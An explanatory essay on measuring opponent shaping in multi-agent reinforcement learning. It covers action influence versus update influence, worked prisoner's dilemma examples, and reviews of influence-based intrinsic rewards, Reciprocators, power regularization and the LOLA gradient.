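# Measuring how much an agent steers the learning of its co-players

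## Influencing an action and influencing what is learned

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies agents, programs that improve their behaviour by trial and error, in environments they share. Each agent learns from the rewards it collects, and those rewards depend on what the others do. A change in one agent's behaviour may therefore change the habits its co-players learn. Opponent shaping is the practice of choosing behaviour for this effect. The "opponent" need not be an adversary, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* offers "co-player" as a less antagonistic word.

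An agent can influence a co-player's next action, and it can also influence what the co-player learns from the encounter and so how it acts later. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) drew this contrast in *The Good Shepherd*, where they objected that researchers mostly test their agents against partners that do not learn. Even in a small repeated game, one effect can be zero while the other is as large as possible.

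### Policies, returns and updates

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. It assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. The parameters are the numbers that determine the policy, such as the weights of a neural network in a large system or a few probabilities in a small game.

The return is the reward an agent collects from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) writes it as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The paper sets γ to 0.96 for the game described below, so a reward 17 rounds away counts for about half as much as a reward now.

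An agent that learns by policy gradient plays for a while, estimates which small change of its parameters would raise its expected return fastest, and takes a step in that direction:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of expected return

In the policy-gradient experiments of Foerster and colleagues, policies change only between batches of episodes (complete runs of the game). This makes influence easier to measure, because a co-player that acts differently within a batch is responding with an unchanged policy, while any change from one batch to the next is learning.

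A naive learner takes this step to increase its own return. It computes the gradient as if the other agents were a fixed part of the environment, although their policies may have changed by the next batch.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here are years in prison, counted as losses. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

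| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets −2 instead of the −1 they would get if both cooperated. Equivalently, each player starts a round at −2, gains 2 if the other player cooperates, and loses 1 if it cooperates itself.

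In the iterated version the same two players play repeatedly, so each can base its choice on earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy that does this, cooperates in the opening round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players average −1 per round and two constant defectors average −2. Foerster and colleagues gave their agents policies with five probabilities, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, which is enough to represent tit-for-tat. Pairs of naive learners mostly failed to find it. With exact gradients they ended at an average of −1.98 per round over 50 training runs, which is close to permanent mutual defection.

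### Two kinds of influence

Action influence is how much an agent's action changes a co-player's action while the co-player's policy stays fixed. To measure it, one swaps the agent's action for another and compares the probabilities of the co-player's next move. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used this quantity as a reward.

Update influence is how much an agent's behaviour changes the policy that a co-player learns, compared with a stated alternative behaviour. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) represents a co-player by an internal state and an update map, a function that takes the current state and the other agent's behaviour and returns the next state. In those terms, update influence is the difference between the states the map returns for the agent's actual behaviour and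 for the alternative, starting from the same state.

The line between responding and learning depends partly on how the co-player is described. Sane and colleagues work with hidden-role games, in which players try to guess one another's secret roles. A co-player revises its belief about the agent's role after each action it sees, but its rule for turning beliefs into moves stays the same. The agent has exerted action influence if the belief counts as part of the situation, and update influence if it counts as the learned state. The same difficulty arises with in-context learning, in which an agent adapts within an episode from the history so far, without changing its weights. In such cases, a measurement means little unless its author specifies what counts as part of the policy.

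### The reciprocity example

This doubt does not arise in the simplest case. A learner and an agent play the prisoner's dilemma above for many rounds. The learner has one parameter, p, and cooperates with probability p in every round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. After each long batch of rounds, it changes p slightly in the direction that increases its average payoff. The agent cooperates with probability a in the round after the learner cooperated, and with probability b in the round after the learner defected.

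Over a long batch the learner cooperates in a share p of the rounds. The agent then cooperates in a share pa + (1 − p)b, which equals b + p(a − b). Starting from −2, adding 2 for each time the agent cooperates and subtracting 1 for each time the learner does, the learner's average payoff comes to

−2 + 2(b + p(a − b)) − p = −2 + 2b + p(2(a − b) − 1)

This is linear in p, and its slope, 2(a − b) − 1, is the learner's gradient. Each additional unit of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by 1 directly and raises it by 2(a − b) through the agent's replies. So p rises when a − b is above one half and falls when it is below.

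Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, prove the same result for a learner whose own choices also depend on the co-player's last move. They call the difference between the two cooperation probabilities, a − b, the degree of reciprocity. A gradient learner moves towards cooperation when its co-player's degree of reciprocity exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit it confers. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, that ratio is one half. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) sorts strategies in a similar way, by whether a lone player's best reply is always to cooperate, always to defect, or anything at all. Strategies of the last kind are called equalizers. In the example, they are the policies with a − b equal to one half, and the learner's gradient against them is zero.

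Suppose the learner starts at p = 0.5 and uses a step size of 0.05. Five policies for the agent then give these results:

| Agent's policy | a | b | Learner's payoff at p = 0.5 | Learner's gradient | p after ten batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | +1 | 1 |
| Equalizer | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin flips | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Constant cooperation | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
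| Constant defection | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −1 | 0 |

The learner becomes a full cooperator against tit-for-tat and a full defector against constant defection. Within each batch, the learner's next move doesn't depend on what the agent has just done, so the agent's action influence on the learner is zero. Its update influence, with constant defection as the alternative, is 0.1 after one batch and 1 after ten, which is the maximum because p is a probability.

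The learner comes to defect just as fast against constant cooperation as against constant defection, because cooperation that doesn't depend on its actions gives it no reason to change them. The agent influences p through the difference between its reply to cooperation and its reply to defection.

The reverse case is a tit-for-tat co-player that never learns. By cooperating first, an agent can switch the co-player's next move from defection to cooperation with certainty, so action influence is at its maximum. The agent cannot change the co-player's policy in the next batch, so update influence is zero. The example already includes this case when the agent plays a fixed tit-for-tat. The learner then has full influence over the agent's actions and none over its policy, and the opposite is true of the agent's influence over the learner.

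### Three choices behind every measure

Measuring influence requires choosing what to change in the influencer, what to measure in the learner, and which baseline to compare against. Published measures differ on all three choices, often even when they have the same name.

A test of influence can change anything from a single action to a whole policy. Suppose the learner in the example estimates a and b from the replies it sees in a batch of 1,000 rounds, with p at one half. About 500 of the agent's moves then follow a cooperation. Switching one of them shifts the estimate of a by 1/500 and the learner's update by 0.0002, whereas switching the whole policy from defection to tit-for-tat shifts the update by 0.1. A test that varies one action at a time could therefore easily miss an influence that a change of policy makes obvious. The "Level of Influence" in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in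 Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023) measures how one agent's total reward depends on the other agent's whole policy, which is drawn from a set of policies.

One can measure the effect on a learner through its parameters, policy or return. Parameters record learning most directly, but they can be misleading in neural networks. Foerster and colleagues point out that a network has a lot of redundancy, so one can permute its weights without changing what it does. Two learners may therefore have very different parameters but behave identically. Comparing their policies avoids this problem, provided one compares them in the situations that matter.

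Of the three, return is the riskiest sign of learning. In the table above, the learner gets the same −1.5 in the first batch against tit-for-tat, the equalizer and coin flips, but it moves to full cooperation against tit-for-tat, moves to full defection against coin flips, and does not change against the equalizer. Constant cooperation and constant defection give it payoffs 2 points apart but teach it exactly the same thing. A measure based on current reward, such as the Level of Influence, can show how much one agent's reward depends on another agent, but not what either is learning. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) comes somewhat closer. It trains a network to estimate what the other agents' Q-values (the return each can expect from a given action in a given state) would be after the influencer had visited a particular situation many times.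 The network predicts their revised expectations, but not their revised policies.

The names of these measures are a poor guide to what they measure. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) describes its measure as one of influence on other agents' "learning processes", but it computes the mutual information between the agents' trajectories, which is how much the path of one reveals about the path of the other. The calculation takes the joint policy as given, so it involves no learning. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses its terms more carefully. It measures how much a learning agent's policy changes over time, and separately measures how much an agent can alter the course of the environment by changing its policy, which it calls influence. Neither quantity is update influence. A learner's policy may change a great deal for reasons unrelated to its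 co-player, so isolating the co-player's effect requires a comparison with how the policy would have changed if the co-player had behaved differently.

That comparison needs a baseline, and the prisoner's dilemma has no neutral one because the game requires a second player. One batch of tit-for-tat moves p by 0.1 relative to constant defection, by 0.05 relative to the equalizer, and by 0.1 relative to constant cooperation, though few people would consider constant defection and constant cooperation the same starting point. All three figures are correct, so a figure for update influence is incomplete without its baseline.

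Comparing an agent that learns with a fixed-policy baseline can show whether its influence depends on how its policy changes. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an update rule that adjusts an agent's policy after every match using only the agent's own experience. The agent played 50 matches of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each 20 rounds long, against a naive learner. Both players began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of them and the agent in 16.4%. To test whether the agent's final policy was enough to produce this result, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with that policy fixed from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so most of the effect came from the way the agent's policy changed. This differs from the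 reciprocity example, where a fixed policy does all the steering.

### What an agent could do, what it did, and why

A measure of update influence can help answer three different questions, and much confusion in this field comes from using evidence about one question to answer another.

One quantity to measure is how far an agent could steer the learner. This depends on the learner and the game, and covers every policy the agent might have played. In the reciprocity example, a − b can range from −1 to 1, so the learner's gradient can range from −3 to +1. With a step size of 0.05, the agent can push p up by at most 0.05 per batch but down by as much as 0.15, using the perverse policy that defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. From p = 0.5, it needs ten batches to make the learner a full cooperator and only four to make it a full defector. Such limits can sometimes be proved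 without an experiment. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) studied a fixed strategy playing against a player that adjusts its own reactive policy to maximise its payoff. They proved that, for one class of fixed strategies, the adapting player always does best by cooperating whenever the other player has just cooperated, so long as the benefit of cooperation is at least about 1.62 times its cost. They also found that the adapting player's payoff may dip before it rises towards that point. A learner that only climbs locally could start on the wrong side of the dip, so the policy it reaches by gradient steps may not be the best one.

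An agent's capacity to steer a learner is separate from the effect it actually had. In the reciprocity example, an agent that flips coins had a large capacity, because it could have turned the learner into a cooperator. But it produced exactly the same updates as a constant defector, so its effect relative to that baseline was zero. The replay by Lee and colleagues is evidence of an effect that did occur, relative to a stated baseline, in one game and against one kind of learner.

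An agent's effect on the learner doesn't show whether the agent behaves as it does because steering raises its payoff. Tit-for-tat has the same effect whether a programmer wrote it by hand, the agent copied it from examples, or training selected it for its results. The payoffs do show when an agent would benefit from steering. In the first batch, with p at one half, tit-for-tat earns the agent −1.5 per round and constant defection earns it −1. Once the learner has settled, tit-for-tat earns −1 and defection −2. With the step size used above, tit-for-tat pulls ahead in total after the eighth batch. Of these two policies, an agent that cares only about the current batch should pick defection, and one that counts the whole series has a reason to prefer tit-for-tat. Extortion, which makes cooperation the learner's best response while the shaper keeps most of the gain, might earn it even more.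 But an agent can have a reason to prefer a policy without that reason having produced its behavior.

By the definition given at the start, behaviour is opponent shaping only if it is chosen for its effect on learning, so a large measured effect does not establish it. Lee and colleagues trained their agent to maximise its return over a whole series of matches, with a naive learner as the partner in two fifths of the base rule's training runs. This training would have reinforced any steering that raised the return, but they claim only that the behaviour is "consistent with" opponent shaping. Their own results support this caution. In the Coin Game, a grid-world relative of the prisoner's dilemma, training for lifetime return produced a rule that behaves almost exactly like ordinary policy gradient, and they conclude that it does not shape its co-player. They suspect that the form of the rule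 prevented it from doing so.

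## Rewards that pay an agent for influencing others

When a designer rewards an agent for influencing its co-players, the reason for that influence is known. The designer adds this intrinsic reward to the reward from the environment. The training program must compute it at every step, so the designer needs an exact formula for influence. The agent will then pursue whatever the formula measures, even where that differs from what the designer intended.

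*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, introduced the best-known formula, which rewards an agent for influencing its co-players' actions. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) instead reward an agent for changing its co-player's expected return, with the aim of changing what the co-player learns.

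### How the social influence reward works

Suppose that agent k has just acted and that co-player j, whose policy can take k's action into account, is about to. Jaques and colleagues compute k's influence on j in four steps:

1. Take the probabilities that j gives to its possible actions, given what k actually did.
2. Swap k's action for an alternative, leave everything else as it was, and work out j's probabilities again. Repeat for other alternatives.
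3. Average j's responses, weighting each of k's possible actions by how likely k was to choose it. The result is j's marginal policy, which is how j would act if it knew k's habits but not k's latest move.
4. Measure how far the probabilities from step 1 are from the marginal policy, and pay k accordingly.

The distance in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the actual probability of one of j's actions and q is its marginal probability, then

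influence of k on j = sum over j's actions of p × ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when k's action makes no difference to j. Agent k's influence reward is the sum of the divergences for all its co-players, and its total reward is a weighted sum of the influence reward and the reward from the environment.

For example, suppose j cooperates with probability 0.9 after k cooperates and 0.1 after k defects, and k does each half the time. The marginal policy then cooperates with probability 0.5. If k cooperates, its influence is

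0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.37 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Defecting also earns 0.37 nats, by symmetry. If j always copied k, either action would earn ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Averaging the reward over k's actions, weighted by how often k takes each one, gives the mutual information between the two agents' actions. In the example, this is again 0.37 nats. Mutual information stays the same if the two agents are swapped, and it describes a whole pattern of play. Jaques and colleagues instead reward the divergence after each action because they expect this to make it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions had an effect.

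The marginal policy depends on how often k cooperates as well as on how j responds. If j's responses stay at 0.9 and 0.1 but k cooperates nine times in ten, the marginal policy cooperates with probability 0.82. Cooperating then earns k only 0.025 nats, defecting earns 1.24, and the average falls to 0.15. If k always cooperates, it earns nothing, although j is exactly as responsive as before. The reward is therefore higher for agents that vary their behaviour. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, an agent would earn the most influence reward by tossing a coin every round, but its average payoff from the game would be −1.5, compared with −1 for steady cooperation.

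### Three experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two grid games, each with five agents that score a point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so greedy picking depletes the supply. In both games, an agent gains in the short run by letting others do the cleaning or hold back from picking, but the group scores less if every agent does this. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

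The main baseline was A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, without any influence reward. Each experiment also had an ablated baseline, which kept the influence agents' extra components but removed the influence reward. The researchers searched over training settings for each version and reported results for the best setting, run with five random seeds.

In the first experiment, agents influenced one another through their ordinary actions. The influencers were a separate group from the agents they influenced, and they moved first. The program read the co-players' action probabilities directly from their policy networks. The baseline agents could see the others' actions but received no reward for influence. Seeing the actions improved results, but adding the influence reward eventually led to a significantly higher collective reward in both games. In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved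 only when it was going after an apple, so a co-player with a narrower view could infer from its movements that an apple had appeared out of sight.

In that experiment, the researchers also tried rewarding the influenced agent, and the best setting in Cleanup did so. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of rewarding the influencer.

The second experiment let agents send messages. At every step, each agent sent one symbol from a small vocabulary, and all the others received it at the next step. The influence reward trained only the policy for sending messages, while the policy for acting in the game learned from the environment's reward alone. In the baseline, both policies learned from the environment's reward alone. Agents that received influence reward for their messages learned faster and collected more reward for most of training. In Cleanup, they did best when the message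 policy received no reward from the environment.

An agent's influence exceeded its own mean in fewer than 10% of time steps. In those steps, messages were closely related to listeners' next actions, whereas the baseline agents showed almost no such coordination. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

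In the third experiment, each agent trained a network to predict its co-players' next actions from their previous actions and what the agent could see. The agent used this model to estimate how co-players would have responded to other actions, so it no longer needed access to their policies. It received influence reward only for co-players in its field of view, because the model predicted their actions more accurately. Baseline agents trained the same network but received no influence reward. They beat A3C, but the agents with the influence reward did better than both.

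The final collective rewards were:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence through a learned model | 392 | 588 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |

Inequity aversion, an earlier method, penalises agents whose rewards differ too much from the group's, so it requires agents to see one another's rewards. The influence reward has the advantage of not requiring this, but no version of it beats inequity aversion in both games.

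The Harvest results also leave out every run in which some agent never learned to collect apples. Jaques and colleagues followed earlier work in excluding these runs. The exclusion is reasonable because an idle agent leaves more apples to regrow, so its failure to learn raises the group's total. When they weighted the totals by how equally agents shared the reward, the influence agents still scored higher. The experiments make a good case that rewarding influence helped in these two games, but five seeds at the best setting are weak evidence of how reliably it would help elsewhere.

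### Are messages safe?

Jaques and colleagues warn that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way". They argue that influence through messages avoids this problem because the speaker has to provide useful information to gain influence. The listener doesn't have to act on a message, and its acting policy learns only from the environment's reward, so it should change its plans only if the message helps it earn more.

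This account is reasonable for a listener that has finished learning, but the reward depends on the listener's policy at each moment of training. Early in training, a listener may react to a symbol only because of its random initial weights, and the speaker still earns influence reward for that reaction. A listener that has stopped learning may also keep reacting to messages that no longer help.

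A competent listener will follow messages as long as they help on average. Suppose a symbol sends the listener to a patch of apples, where it gains 1 point if the message is true and loses 1 point if the message is false, while ignoring the symbol brings nothing. If the speaker tells the truth 60% of the time and the listener can't tell which messages are true, the listener does best to follow every one, gaining an average of 0.2 points per message. The speaker can therefore mislead it 40% of the time without losing influence. Jaques and colleagues say that a speaker has no reason to lie when agents meet repeatedly, because it would lose influence, though they concede that this may fail in one-off encounters. In the example, repeated meetings limit the lying but don't rule it out. A speaker rewarded only for influence gains nothing by lying. In Harvest, however, the best setting also gave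 the message policy the environment's reward, and a speaker competing for apples might gain by sending others the wrong way.

A speaker can also leave a listener worse off even when the listener is right to obey. If a symbol reliably comes before a 50-point fine unless the listener leaves the orchard, obeying is better than ignoring the threat, but the listener would be better off without the speaker. A message that helps the listener can also hurt everyone else. In Harvest, directions to the last apples in a patch are valuable to whoever receives them, but following them may stop the patch from growing back.

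The correlations don't establish that the messages helped, because a run in which training went well could produce both attentive listeners and high scores, whatever the messages contained. A more direct test would be to scramble a trained speaker's messages and check whether the listeners' rewards fell. The comparison with the ablated baseline is better evidence than the correlations, since it shows that rewarding influential messages raised the group's total reward. It supports the claim that messages helped on average in two games, but doesn't guarantee that influence by message is cooperative.

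### A fixed policy and a missing direction

This reward treats the co-player's policy as fixed, because it computes every response, actual or hypothetical, with the same network weights. Jaques and colleagues also hold constant the co-player's observations and the memory its network has built up during the episode, which they need to do to isolate the effect of one action. As a result, an agent earns nothing for having gradually changed the co-player's memory, let alone its weights.

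In the reciprocity example from the last section, a tit-for-tat agent would receive no influence reward from the learner it turns into a full cooperator, because that learner's moves never depend on the agent's last action. The reward can still produce update influence as a by-product. In Cleanup, the influencer's movements affected its co-players only because they had learned to interpret those movements. To measure this effect on their learning, one would compare what the co-players learned with what they would have learned alongside an agent without the influence reward.

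The reward also doesn't depend on the direction of influence. In the worked example, if j cooperated with probability 0.1 after k cooperated and 0.9 after k defected, k would still receive 0.37 nats. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the reward ignores whether the influence benefits the agent or its targets. Ammar Fayad and Majd Ibrahim, in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, object that it ignores the "quality" of influence. Zhou and colleagues point out that the KL divergence measures how much a distribution over actions has changed but not how, so an agent can't use it to push a co-player towards actions with better results.

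In one of the original experiments, Jaques and colleagues built a small environment in which one agent could free another by opening a box. Agents without the influence reward never did so, and those with it did so in 88% of runs. This does not show that the reward favours kind actions, because the most influential action available was also a kind one. Shutting a co-player in a box might change its behaviour just as much, and the formula would not reward that any less.

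### Reciprocators

Zhou and colleagues, who call their agents Reciprocators, measure influence in terms of return, which gives it a direction. The value influence of one agent's action on another is the difference between the other agent's expected return given everyone's actual actions and its average return if the influencer had drawn its action afresh from its own policy. The idea comes from *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, which introduced a similar measure, the Value of Interaction, because mutual information doesn't show whether an interaction is worth anything. That paper averages the measure over whole trajectories and uses it to encourage exploration in cooperative tasks, while Zhou and colleagues apply it to single actions.

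In the prisoner's dilemma, a co-player's cooperation is worth 2 points to the Reciprocator. If the co-player cooperates half the time, the Reciprocator expects 1 point from this source, so cooperation has a value influence of +1 and defection of −1. (These figures count only the immediate payoff. The full measure includes effects on later rewards.)

The Reciprocator also keeps a running score, the influence balance. At each step it adds the co-player's influence on its own return and subtracts its influence on the co-player's. A positive balance means that the Reciprocator owes the co-player a favour. The intrinsic reward is a product:

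reciprocal reward = influence balance before the step × Reciprocator's value influence on the co-player in this step

Suppose both players have been cooperating half the time, and in the first round the co-player cooperates while the Reciprocator defects. The balance goes from 0 to 1 − (−1) = 2. In the second round the Reciprocator earns a reciprocal reward of 2 × 1 = 2 for cooperating or 2 × (−1) = −2 for defecting. The experiments on this game gave this reward a weight of 5, so these become +10 and −10, far more than the 1 point the Reciprocator loses by cooperating. If the co-player had defected while the Reciprocator cooperated, the balance would be −2 and the Reciprocator would be rewarded for harming the co-player. Subtracting the Reciprocator's own influence lets its response bring the balance back toward zero. Otherwise it might go on rewarding or punishing the co-player indefinitely.

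The reciprocal reward gives the Reciprocator an incentive to raise the co-player's return after the co-player does something helpful and lower it after something harmful. A co-player that learns from its returns should then come to prefer the helpful actions. Unconditional favours wouldn't teach it to cooperate, just as constant cooperation didn't in the reciprocity example.

The formula contains no learning step, however. It measures effects on expected return under current policies and relies on a theory about how the co-player will respond to those effects. This keeps the method simple, because a Reciprocator doesn't have to know its co-player's learning rule, whereas LOLA, the shaping method of Foerster and colleagues, computes its own gradient through the co-player's update. But the Reciprocator maximises its reward within single episodes, so it never receives credit for the learning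 it brings about in later ones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that they chose the weight on the reciprocal reward by hand.

#### Results in the prisoner's dilemma

Zhou and colleagues had Reciprocators play the iterated prisoner's dilemma against several other learners, using exact gradients. One of these was Model-Free Opponent Shaping (MFOS), which trains a shaper over many complete learning runs of its co-player. The average rewards included these:

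| Pairing | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator and naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator and Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator and MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 |
| MFOS and naive learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |

The two players' returns in each pairing determine how often each cooperated, through the last section's payoff formula. The naive learner cooperated in about 2% of rounds with another naive learner and about 96% with a Reciprocator. With a naive co-player as the baseline, the Reciprocator's update influence is therefore large.

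By the same calculation, the naive learner cooperated with MFOS about 94% of the time, almost as often as with the Reciprocator. But MFOS cooperated only about 53% of the time in return, while the Reciprocator did so about 95% of the time. A measure of update influence based on the learner's rate of cooperation would barely distinguish the two shapers, even though they treated the learner very differently.

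When the agents had to learn from sampled games rather than exact gradients, the Reciprocator still shaped the naive learner, but its own cooperation went up and down. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the baseline in value influence. Once the learner cooperates predictably, its actual action hardly differs from its average one, so its measured influence falls towards zero and the reciprocal reward fades. The Reciprocator then goes back to exploiting the learner, which defects more. This raises the learner's measured influence again, and the cycle repeats. The social influence reward has the same weakness, since it also compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour, so an agent that always acts reliably earns no reward for doing so.

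#### Results in Coins

Coins is a grid game in which each of two players has a colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin and loses points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. The paper's text gives this penalty as 1 point, but a figure caption gives 2, which fits the paper's remark that collecting coins indiscriminately earns nothing on average. Over eight seeds, naive learners that trained with a Reciprocator took a significantly higher proportion of their own coins than those that trained with MFOS. They still collected coins at close to the maximum rate, so their preference between colours had changed.

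This check matters because a learner can also stop taking its co-player's coins if it gets hardly any coins at all. MFOS came closer to this case, since it reached the coins before the naive learner could. Zhou and colleagues agree with an earlier analysis that this suppresses the co-player's learning rather than shaping it.

Two Reciprocators together earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with a published figure of about 2 for a version of LOLA that has to estimate its co-player's policy. This comparison is weaker evidence of shaping because both players had an intrinsic reward for reciprocating, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this arguably turns the dilemma into a cooperative game. They also note that Coins is an easy test of shaping, since the current position often reveals what the players did earlier. They lacked the computing resources to try a harder set of games that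 requires longer memory.

### Influence on team-mates' estimates and futures

Fayad and Ibrahim tie influence more directly to learning. They use the network described in the last section to predict team-mates' revised Q-values. Learning moves each Q-value towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. The influence function is the average squared gap between the network's predictions and these targets, and the influencer tries to reduce it while also pursuing its own return.

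This reward is meant to help team-mates reach their goals faster, but a small gap between what they expect and what they get shows only that their expectations are accurate. A team-mate that always fails, and expects to, has a gap of zero. Fayad and Ibrahim's method partly avoids this problem because the influencer is also trained to increase its own return, which in a cooperative task usually depends on the team's success. A Reciprocator's reward instead depends on whether its action raised or lowered the co-player's return.

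The results are encouraging but mixed. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, removing the influence function raised collisions in a team of three from 0.19 to 0.38 per episode and left the agents further from their targets. With six agents, collisions rose from 1.29 to 1.59 and the distance didn't change. In a sparse-reward task where two agents must open doors for each other, the full method succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 25% for the social influence reward. But the full method also rewards novel behaviour, so that gap can't be attributed to the influence function alone.

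*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the co-players' policies fixed and follows the effects of an action for longer. In its example, an agent chasing prey steps aside for a team-mate. The team-mate may make the same next move either way, but it is in a better position a few steps later. To detect this, the method compares the agent's actual action with a set of alternatives, usually 64, in the same situation. A learned model of the environment predicts the next few steps in each case, with all agents using their current policies after the first step. The agent's score is the average difference between its team-mates' predicted states under the actual action and under the alternatives.

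A large effect may be harmful, so Yu and colleagues multiply the score by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team's situation, judged by the environment's reward alone, has improved more than expected. On six StarCraft combat maps, agents trained with this method won 86.0% of games on average, compared with 78.1% for an earlier one-step influence reward and 73.3% for the same kind of learner without an intrinsic reward.

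On three of these maps, they also removed each component in turn:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Three steps, with gate | 88.8% |
| Three steps, no gate | 84.4% |
| One step, with gate | 82.5% |
| No influence reward | 75.6% |

Looking further ahead mattered slightly more here than filtering out harmful influence. That may be because these are team games, in which an agent gains nothing by hurting a teammate. Whether influence is helpful or harmful would probably matter more in a social dilemma.

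The gate is also the same for the whole team at any given step, so an agent that gets in a team-mate's way during a successful attack still earns a reward for its effect. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, assigns credit more precisely by combining an agent's influence on a co-player's next action with that action's value to the team, compared with what the co-player would do on average.

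Predicting more than three steps ahead brought no further improvement. At eight steps the win rate on the three maps was 74.7%, and at ten it was 68.2%, worse than with no influence reward. By then, the model's predictions no longer distinguished actions with large effects from actions with small ones. Update influence happens over whole batches of games, so predicting further ahead in this way is unlikely to capture it.

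### Penalising or monitoring influence

A designer can also use a measure of influence as a penalty. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Li and Dennis, applies this idea to agents that have become too dependent on one another. They measure power as a co-player's ability to influence an agent's reward. An agent then balances its task reward against the concentration of power, either through an intrinsic reward or by training on examples of adversarial behaviour. The aim is a team that can survive the failure or betrayal of any one member.

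Zhou and colleagues describe the one-step version of this measure as the most negative value influence that the co-player could have, where value influence is their own measure. A Reciprocator's reward depends on the action it took, whereas power depends on every action a co-player might take. A co-player that could harm an agent therefore has power over it, even if it has never harmed the agent. The penalty also gives the agent exposed to influence a reason to avoid situations in which others could hurt it.

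Penalising the influencer would be riskier. If a designer reversed the sign of the social influence reward to stop an agent from steering others, the agent could avoid the penalty by always taking the same action, since its actual action would then never differ from its usual one. Its co-players would remain as responsive to its actions as before. With the learned-model version, the agent could also avoid the penalty by keeping away from the others, because the calculation covers only co-players in its field of view. Jaques and colleagues note that the positive reward may instead encourage agents to stay close together. A strong penalty would also make cooperation harder, because two agents carrying an object have to respond to each other and the formula can't distinguish this influence from manipulation.

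Monitoring avoids these distortions, because an agent gains nothing from a high or low reading. *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* uses its Level of Influence this way, to describe how strongly the agents in a scenario affect one another. In the message experiment, Jaques and colleagues also measured the mutual information between messages and actions in baseline agents that earned nothing for influence, and found almost none. Such a low reading is more informative than the same reading from an agent trained with a penalty on influence, which may have learned to lower the reading without giving up the influence.

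## The part of a gradient that runs through another agent's learning

Unlike the formulas in the last section, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) includes the step by which a co-player learns. Foerster and colleagues designed it so that an agent tries to raise the return it will get after its co-player's next update, rather than the return it gets now. One part of the resulting gradient runs through the co-player's learning. A researcher can compute that part separately, so it is a candidate measure of update influence.

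### Deriving the LOLA update

Let x stand for the agent's parameters and y for the learner's. V(x, y) is the agent's expected return and W(x, y) is the learner's. A naive learner with step size η changes its parameters by

Δy = η × ∂W/∂y

The agent wants to maximise V(x, y + Δy). If the learner's step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V(x, y + Δy) ≈ V(x, y) + Δy × ∂V/∂y

Differentiating this with respect to x produces three terms, which Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, write out in full:

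- direct term: ∂V/∂x
- shaping term: η × ∂²W/∂x∂y × ∂V/∂y
- look-ahead term: Δy × ∂²V/∂x∂y

(With many parameters, the second derivatives are matrices.) A naive learner follows only the direct term. The shaping term exists because the co-player's step Δy depends on x. The look-ahead term accounts for that step but treats it as fixed. Foerster and colleagues leave out the look-ahead term because they want the agent to change the co-player's step rather than adapt to it.

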